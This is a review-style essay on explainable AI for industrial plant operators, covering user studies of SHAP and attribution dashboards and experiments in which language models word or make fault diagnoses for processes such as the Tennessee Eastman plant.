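Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired plant at Boxberg in eastern Germany. An autoencoder looked for anomalies in historical data from the unit. In September 2023, the team presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre and then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room and field operators, with experience ranging from a few months to 40 years. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely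 helpful"):

| Part of the dashboard | What it showed | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly history | The strength of anomalies over time | Very helpful; one operator wanted an alert above a set threshold |
| Signal contributions | A ring chart of each signal's share of the anomaly | The most helpful explanation |
| Actual and expected trends | A signal's readings beside the values the autoencoder expected | Mostly "absolutely helpful", because existing screens lack this comparison |
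| Similar past anomalies | Earlier periods with a similar pattern of errors | Helpful if someone had recorded the cause or the repair |
| Related alarms | The number and text of alarms during the anomaly | Helpful, because it saved a manual search |

The operators liked the ring chart because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Field operators also found the dashboard useful for this, since they normally discuss a problem at the control-room screens before going out. But they wanted plain names for the sensors, because a new field operator may not be able to read the plant's equipment codes. The team later added a short text summary of each anomaly and a tool that decodes the equipment codes.

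All five agreed that the AI should only raise alerts and never intervene on its own. They had more doubts about features that let operators correct the model, because if some colleagues habitually rejected its alerts, retraining on their answers could teach it to ignore real anomalies.

In a short interview, the Boxberg operators could judge how useful a correct ring chart would be, but not how often it would be correct. For each signal, the chart adds up the autoencoder's errors during the anomaly. In tests by Fung and colleagues on other neural networks, the signal with the largest error was usually not the manipulated one. The operators were also giving their opinions to the team that had built the dashboard, which may have made their ratings more generous.

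### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so their results do not contradict each other:

| | Copper mine and pulp mill | Boxberg |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Understand a forecast | Investigate an anomaly |
| Main display | Matrix of the model's sensor weights | Ring chart of each signal's share of the error |
| Measure | Comprehension and use of the explanations | Stated helpfulness |
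| Operators | 14 | 5 |

The difference in task probably matters most. After an anomaly, an operator has to decide where to look, and a ranking of signals suggests an answer. An operator who sees a worrying forecast has to decide what to adjust, but the sensor that best predicts kappa may measure something nobody can change. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook similarly describes a mismatch between importance scores and causal thinking in forecasting, but reports that operators rated the scores the most helpful explanation for anomalies. The flotation dashboard shown in the guidebook has past cases, sensor trends, an uncertainty band and a list of models, but no importance scores.

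The way the studies questioned operators also favoured Boxberg. At the mine and the mill, facilitators asked operators to explain what they saw without first telling them what it meant, which exposed misunderstandings. The Boxberg team presented the dashboard and then asked for ratings, and an operator could have given the ring chart the top rating while misreading it.

In a later pulp-mill trial of the display of past cases described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had five operators rate their own understanding of the importance scores, and all five gave themselves six out of seven. By then a bar chart had replaced the matrix, and the facilitators had introduced both types of explanation beforehand. The trial also included factual questions, but the examples given were about when a plotted value was highest or lowest, which an operator could answer without knowing what importance meant. The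 improvement may therefore reflect the clearer chart, the introduction or an easier measure.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Even if only 55% of operators found a chart helpful, all five operators in a random sample would find it helpful about one time in twenty.

### SHAP did not help people judge alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested Shapley values outside a plant. Its 159 participants, mostly students, had to decide whether a model's positive predictions were correct, much as an operator decides whether an alarm is genuine.

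In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five facts about each person and the model's confidence in its prediction. They judged ten cases without SHAP and then again with a SHAP chart. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. A further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is evidence that SHAP had little or no benefit. On a separate set of cases, participants reported almost the same mental effort with and without SHAP, at 4.81 and 4.74 on a nine-point scale.

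The 57 participants in the second experiment had a different task, predicting whether pupils would pass mathematics from 13 facts per case. Again, there was no significant difference in accuracy or effort, but the estimate was much less precise. The odds of a correct answer with SHAP could have been anywhere from half to more than twice the odds without it. The data on speed did not suit the planned analysis, so the experiment could not show whether SHAP saved time.

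The SHAP charts did change which facts people considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for it. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases they analysed, but no case in which SHAP led people to ignore a fact they would otherwise have used.

In this experiment, SHAP gave people more to consider and did not lead them to ignore anything, which counts against the argument that scores help operators by narrowing their search. The effect could be different with 52 sensors, because nobody can examine them all in a few minutes. Locating a fault is also a different task from judging whether an alert is correct, and a chart that doesn't help with one might help with the other.

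### Heatmaps for factory inspectors

The strongest evidence that an explanation can improve industrial work comes from image inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. All workers saw a reference image of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. The heatmaps showed where a board differed from a faultless one and did not use Shapley values.

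The results cover 48 workers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good boards and the accuracy on defective ones, so a worker cannot score well just by approving everything:

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
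| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers who saw only its score did worse than if they had always followed it. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged five of the 200 images. The average worker wrongly overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions with the score alone, but only about three with the heatmap. Most of the improvement therefore came from workers rejecting fewer correct predictions, although they also caught more of the AI's mistakes.

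A heatmap suits this task because the worker can check it immediately. If the heatmap marks an empty space where the reference image has a component, the board is defective. A high score for a cooling valve is harder to check, because several faults can open the valve. The result is more relevant to a field operator who can inspect the marked equipment than to a control-room operator who has only the readings.

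### When an explanation makes people too trusting

In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues found signs of over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. In the experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, and the share of correct AI predictions they followed from 72.4% to 82.1%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those without heatmaps overruled 57.7%. The AI made about five errors in the 50 images, so this difference depends on few cases. Lesions are often small and easy to overlook, which may have made the AI's mistakes harder to spot than on circuit boards.

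The heatmaps still helped overall because the AI was usually right. With them, the average radiologist accepted about four more correct predictions and about 0.3 more incorrect ones. Assuming people kept responding the same way and every error counted equally, heatmaps would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 58% of cases.

Hospitals would be unlikely to use a system that poor, but in the tests by Fung and colleagues, the signal with the largest error was the wrong one even more often. The comparison is rough because finding a faulty sensor is a different task, and people may learn to distrust a chart that often misleads them. Still, a persuasive chart could do harm if operators check only the sensors it highlights.

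Poor explanations can also reduce the benefit of good ones. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Participants also saw deliberately biased explanations, which may have made them less willing to trust the accurate ones.

### SHAP for engineers improving a process

Engineers can use SHAP without the time pressure of a live fault. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with the semiconductor manufacturer Hitachi ABB, where chip production involves many steps and it is often hard to tell why chips fail. Their method has three stages:

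1. Train a model to predict quality from measurements taken throughout production.
2. Use SHAP to estimate how much each production step contributes to variation in quality.
3. Have experts choose improvements for the most important steps, and test them in production.

In a field experiment on one transistor chip, the chosen improvements reduced yield loss by 21.7% compared with the average in the historical sample. A 10% yield loss, for example, would fall to about 7.8%. Hitachi ABB then adopted the method, and yield loss on another chip fell by 51.3%.

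The study by Senoner and colleagues is the best evidence here that people can use Shapley values to improve industrial results. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from SHAP, because it compared the results with past production, not with improvements that engineers chose using another method. Senoner and colleagues do argue that traditional methods can miss important causes of poor quality.

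The engineers also had safeguards that an operator lacks during an alarm. They used SHAP to decide where to look, experts decided what to change, and the experiment tested whether the change worked. If a high score had reflected only a correlation, the experiment could have revealed this before a wider rollout, but an operator with ten minutes to respond has no time to run one.

### The claim that scores are rarely actionable

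Reviews often state that attribution scores are of little use on the factory floor. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, write that methods such as SHAP are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". The only source they cite for this is another review, a January 2026 survey of explanation methods in manufacturing.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the claim with a system that monitors tiredness in factory workers. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors of fatigue, but the system's dashboard did not turn these into instructions. They would prefer advice such as lowering a workbench to reduce overhead reaching. The example covers only one dashboard and does not include a test of whether workers or supervisors could have acted on the scores.

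The survey was also not designed to settle this question. Its search terms covered worker fatigue, scheduling and human feedback, but not explanation methods or fault diagnosis. Pereira and colleagues call for user studies of explanations tailored to different roles.

Operators want information they can use. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, based on a design process that included experienced operators of a pulp-making process at every stage, lists immediately usable insights among its main recommendations. Whether attribution scores provide such insights depends on the action. The Boxberg operators expected the ring chart to help them decide where to send someone. Scores seem much less useful for deciding how far to cut a reactor's feed, because they contain neither a remedy nor a forecast of its effect.

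### Testing the scores in a control room

Recent research uses more realistic conditions. *Managing the unexpected (2025)* describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The participants, mostly chemical-engineering students with an average age of 25, formed four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, including better-organised alarms, on-screen procedures and, for one group, an AI decision-support system. The experiment can help show whether AI support improves people's responses to alarms, but it cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself because only one group had the AI.

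To test whether attribution scores help operators, researchers would need to give two groups the same faults and alarms, and show the scores to only one group. Some faults should produce a misleading top score, as a faulty temperature sensor in a control loop can. The researchers could measure how quickly operators reached the right equipment, whether they chose the right response, and whether they kept searching when the top score was misleading. They could run the test in a simulator to avoid endangering a plant.

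Finding enough operators for an experiment would be difficult. Suppose half of them normally diagnose a fault correctly and the scores raise this to 70%. If each operator diagnosed only one fault, the experiment would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. It would need far fewer if each operator diagnosed many faults, some with the scores and some without.

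## Whether a language model can turn scores into a usable explanation

If operators find attribution scores hard to read, developers can keep the scores and have a language model put them into words. The operator then gets a short paragraph instead of a chart. Researchers have built such systems for power lines, grinding machines, machine tools and the Tennessee Eastman process, but the language model's role varies a good deal:

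| Role | What the model receives | What it might write about the cooled reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Wording a diagnosis | The diagnosis and the scores | "The detector reports fouling, mainly because of the valve position and coolant flow." |
| Adding process knowledge | The same, plus plant documents or its own training | "Warm water would also open the valve. Check the inlet temperature." |
| Making the diagnosis | Readings or scores, but no diagnosis | "The jacket is probably fouling." |

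### What better wording cannot supply

A Shapley chart of the reactor alarm shows only that the valve position and coolant flow raised the fault score. A language model that receives only this chart has to either omit or make up the likely cause, the time left to act and the remedy.

Rewording the scores also adds no information about causes. Warmer cooling water and fouling can produce the same chart. If fouling causes 70% of the alarms with that chart, a language model given only the chart can do no better than answer "fouling" every time, and it will be wrong 30% of the time.

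A language model with process knowledge can link each chart pattern to its cause if two faults produce different charts. If the charts are the same, it can suggest a measurement that would distinguish the causes, such as the temperature of the water entering the cooling system. Any gain in diagnosis therefore has to come from extra readings or from process knowledge, which the developer can supply or the model may have learned in training.

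### Explaining an optimiser's advice

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, used a language model only to word the explanations. Their system explains recommended settings, rather than faults, for high-pressure grinding rolls, which crush ore between two rotating rolls. An optimiser recommends a pressure and a speed, and GradientSHAP divides each change in the recommendation among the inputs, such as production targets and ore size. GPT-5 then turns the scores into text, with some background on the machine.

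GradientSHAP took about 8 seconds, while KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples took 363 seconds, more than 40 times as long. However, the team found that KernelSHAP needs only about 100 samples for stable results, which takes 38 seconds, about five times as long as GradientSHAP.

Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation first. Raw SHAP values didn't help readers who were unfamiliar with the method. The reviewers also preferred rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8. The team removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary at the top. No operators took part, and a formal user study is still to come.

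In one example, the optimiser lowered the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. According to the text, a coarser product target lowered it by about 3.5 bar and coarser ore raised it by about 0.5 bar. This is a true causal explanation because the optimiser calculated its advice from those inputs.

The same kind of sentence can be false when it explains an alarm. "The reactor has a fault because the cooling valve is open" presents the valve's contribution to the detector's output as the cause of the fault, when the fault caused the valve to open. The word "because" can therefore mislead operators about the cause, which the chart leaves open.

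### Fluent text that does not match the evidence

A language model can also misreport the scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) notes that a model may reverse the sign of a SHAP value that seems counterintuitive. In a plant, a surprising score may be the most useful one. For example, Gravanis and colleagues found a large negative score for the stripper temperature in fault 8, and the disturbed feed enters the plant at the stripper.

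Software can catch many of these errors. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections to the language model that wrote the text. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which concerns education data, also requires the baseline, the cited contributions and a stated remainder to add up to the predictive model's output. In the earlier three-sensor alarm, the fault probability was 0.95. If a text cites only coolant flow and temperature, their contributions and the baseline add up to 0.05 + 0.425 + 0.325 = 0.80, so the text would have to state a remainder of 0.15.

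Developers don't always check the text that the language model writes. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, detect power-line faults from three currents and three voltages, then send SHAP and LIME results to a language model. They report a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998 and conclude that the explanations are reliable, but neither figure assesses the generated text. Their fidelity measure tests whether the SHAP scores add up to the detector's output, which KernelSHAP guarantees by design. The system also sends both figures to the language model, which could present them to readers as a sign of reliability.

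The machining system in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* shows how much accuracy depends on the input and the instructions. A neural network classifies the wear of a cutting tool from its vibration. The software then prepares an evidence record with the classifier's confidence, the five most influential features, their recent trends, a second classifier's opinion and a recommended action. It measures each feature's influence by replacing that feature with its average and rerunning the network, so these are not Shapley values. The team tested three set-ups on 552 cases:

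| Input | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted wear and confidence only | Minimal | 228 of 349 readable reports invented claims about features or trends |
| Full evidence record | Minimal | 126 of 552 reports passed the checks on numbers and facts |
| Full evidence record | Detailed | 550 of 552 reports were fully faithful; the other two were unreadable |

The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the full record and detailed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 543 faithful reports and Qwen3.8-Max produced 551, and most of their failures were timeouts.

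A language model's report can be faithful to the classifier's prediction and still be wrong about the tool. The classifier scored about 98% on new passes by tools in its training data but only 56% on other tools, and the language model would describe both sets of predictions equally faithfully. A warning flag appears when the classifier's confidence is low or the second classifier gives a different result. It caught nine of ten errors on tools from the training data.

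### Detectors that decide and rules that check the text

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, goes further in limiting what the language model can do. Conventional detectors watch one sensor, either a tank level or a vessel temperature. When its readings become abnormal, they decide whether the process has changed, the instrument is failing or something has corrupted the data on the way. If they cannot tell, they return "undetermined". The language model receives this decision and the evidence for it, which consists of statistical test results instead of Shapley values. Its reply has to pass six rules:

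1. **Format:** the reply contains the required fields.
2. **Cause:** it names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. **Numbers:** every number matches one in the supplied facts, allowing for rounding.
4. **Next check:** it recommends a check from the approved list for that cause.
5. **No contradiction:** no sentence asserts a different cause.
6. **Length:** the explanation has at most 80 words.

For the third rule, a number *x* written with *d* decimals must be close enough to some number *a* in the facts:

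$$|x-a|\le \tfrac12\cdot 10^{-d}$$

If the facts give a change of 4.23 standard deviations, a reply can say "4.2" but not "4.3". If a reply breaks any rule or the language model's server fails, the operator sees a standard text filled in from the evidence. In the tests, switching to this text after a server failure took at most 10.3 seconds.

Klymenko tested the system on 260 simulated incidents with four models small enough to run on a local computer. One model ran through two software frameworks, giving 1,300 explanations in total. Of these, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket. The explanations contained no content errors of the kinds the rules cover, so the test shows that the models followed their instructions but gives little evidence of how well the rules would catch a model that did not.

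An explanation could also pass with very little information. The smallest model quoted a measurement in only 14% of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition of the cause. The largest quoted one in 65%, but typically took 15 seconds to reply, compared with 0.23 seconds for the smallest.

Klymenko then rated 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 of them faithful. All four failures came from one model, which, for example, described growing noise as a constant offset. Two of the 46 faithful explanations still wrongly gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the length of time a sensor had been stuck. The error passed Rule 3 because the number was in the facts. Klymenko, who had built the system, was the only rater, and no operator judged whether the explanations were useful.

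The experiment also tested whether the models could diagnose faults themselves. Given the detectors' evidence but not their decision, the models identified the true cause in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. Given only the raw readings, the models were right in 5% to 41% of incidents, and two of them named the instrument as the cause almost every time.

The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error, as the second rule requires. Letting the models overrule the detectors would have caused more errors, because even the most accurate model found the true cause in only 9 of the 26 incidents and disagreed with 89 of the detectors' 234 correct decisions. Klymenko's models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so these results do not show what the strongest current models can do.

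### Comparing the language model with a template

A developer who wants only better wording may not need a language model. In the machining study, three engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, compared three kinds of report on the same 100 cases without knowing which was which. The basic template listed the evidence in fixed sentences. The improved one grouped features by whether they supported the prediction, described their trends and matched the urgency of the wording to the recommended action. The engineers gave these average ratings out of five:

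| Quality | Basic template | Improved template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in making a decision | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The improved template closes 59% to 77% of the gap between the basic template and the language model. It takes less than a hundredth of a second, while the language model takes about ten seconds. The language model's remaining advantage may come from relating pieces of evidence to each other, for example by pointing out that the features disagree and their trends have reversed.

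The ratings measure how useful the reports seemed, not whether the engineers replaced tools at the right time. A more persuasive report could also make them more confident in wrong predictions. The system also instructs the language model not to suggest physical causes, which makes it less likely to invent them but prevents it from contributing process knowledge that could improve a diagnosis.

### FaultExplainer and the choice of six variables

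In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave the language model more freedom in FaultExplainer, which detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman process with the T² index and picks the six variables that contribute most to it. It calculates these contributions with the partial-contribution formula, so they are Shapley values, although the team does not call them that. The language model receives the six variables' names, their changes from normal and a description of the plant, and proposes three possible causes. Users can ask follow-up questions in a chat window, which fits Miller's finding that explanations are part of a conversation.

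The team tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on the 15 faults with known causes. The index missed four of these, including fault 4 (warmer reactor cooling water), so the language models had nothing to explain in those cases. When given a list of the 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included the right one among its three answers for seven of the other eleven faults, and o1-preview did so for nine. The team accepted closely related faults as correct.

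These figures overstate the models' performance. If only the first answer counts, they fall to four for GPT-4o and five for o1-preview. GPT-4o also included the loss of feed A among its three answers for all eleven faults, so its success on that fault is little evidence that it can diagnose it. Without the list, each model proposed a correct or related cause for eight of the eleven faults.

Some wrong answers were too convincing. An explanation may fit every reading the model received but conflict with others. Fault 13, for example, is a slow change in reaction speed. Without the list, o1-preview blamed a fall in the supply of feed D and explained how this could account for all six changes. The plant's measurement of feed D flow could have tested this explanation, but it was not among the six variables the model received.

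Fault 10 is a varying temperature in feed C, but o1-preview attributed it to the speed of the reactions. Khan and colleagues attribute the error partly to the choice of variables, which they consider only indirectly related to the cause. However, the six chosen variables included the temperature, steam flow and steam valve of the stripper, where feed C enters the plant. These were useful clues for a reader who knew the layout, so the model's mistake was at least partly a failure to apply process knowledge.

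### Newer models on the same plant

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven much newer models on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Each run was either normal or had fault 1, 4, 6, 13 or 15. The models diagnosed each run from a numerical summary of all 52 variables, instead of a selection of six, along with an outline of the plant and a definition of each fault. They then diagnosed the same runs again with a suggestion from a conventional classifier trained on 300 other runs.

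| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone, on average | 64.7% |
| Language models with the classifier's suggestion, on average | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Ideal choice between the language model's own answer and the classifier's | 92.8% |

The best language model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the classifier's 83.3% without help. Klymenko's small models did much worse, although the tasks differ. Researchers have published so much about the Tennessee Eastman process that the models may have learned about it in training. They would know less about an ordinary plant whose drawings and fault history are private.

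The classifier's suggestions helped the average model, but most models used them poorly. In 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the language model's own answer was wrong, the model's final answer was still wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 15 corrections it was offered. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the corrections it was offered, but gave up nine of its twelve correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Telling the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either did not improve their accuracy.

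The language models raised far fewer false alarms on normal runs than the classifier, which reported a fault in 14 of the 25 (56%). The language models did so in 4.6% of cases on their own and 9.7% with the classifier's suggestion. Fewer false alarms could matter more to an operator than a few points of accuracy. But Kim deliberately used a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so a better one would leave less room for improvement.

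Kim's test did not use attribution scores, and the models returned only a fault label. The test therefore shows what language models can diagnose from readings and a plant description, but not whether their explanations would help an operator.

### Supplying process knowledge

Kim also tested the effect of adding physical knowledge, using vibration data from damaged bearings. Each time a ball rolls over a defect in a bearing's outer ring, it causes a small shock. The shocks repeat at a frequency that depends on the bearing's dimensions and speed. In one example, the expected frequency was 107.3 Hz, and the signal had a peak at 108.4 Hz that was more than 23 times as strong as the background.

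The models first diagnosed each bearing from a general summary of its vibration, then from a version with the expected frequencies, the signal strength at each one and the type of damage each one indicates. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 66.1% on one dataset and from 34.6% to 70.3% on another. On a third it barely changed, from 50.0% to 51.4%, while false alarms rose from 26.1% to 87.5% of healthy bearings.

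These gains came from combining physical knowledge with a calculation that applied it to the signal. In a separate test, Kim regrouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by plant section without adding information. This did not make the models less likely to follow wrong advice.

Much of the necessary knowledge about a chemical plant is in its piping and instrumentation diagrams. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to convert these into a graph that a language model can search. A model that looked up where feed C enters the Tennessee Eastman plant would find that it enters at the stripper, which o1-preview missed.

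Even a model with the right information may choose the wrong cause. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examined how language models trace failures in software services. In 84% to 95% of the cases where Qwen3.7-Plus blamed the wrong service, it had considered the right one during its analysis. It also tended to name the type of failure after the most prominent symptom. A Shapley chart could encourage the same mistake in a plant, because the sensor at the top of the chart often shows the most prominent symptom.

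The study suggests giving capable models tools that look for evidence against an explanation. For the cooled reactor, such a tool could fetch the temperature of the incoming water before the model names a cause. A normal reading would make warm water a less likely cause and fouling or a valve problem more likely.
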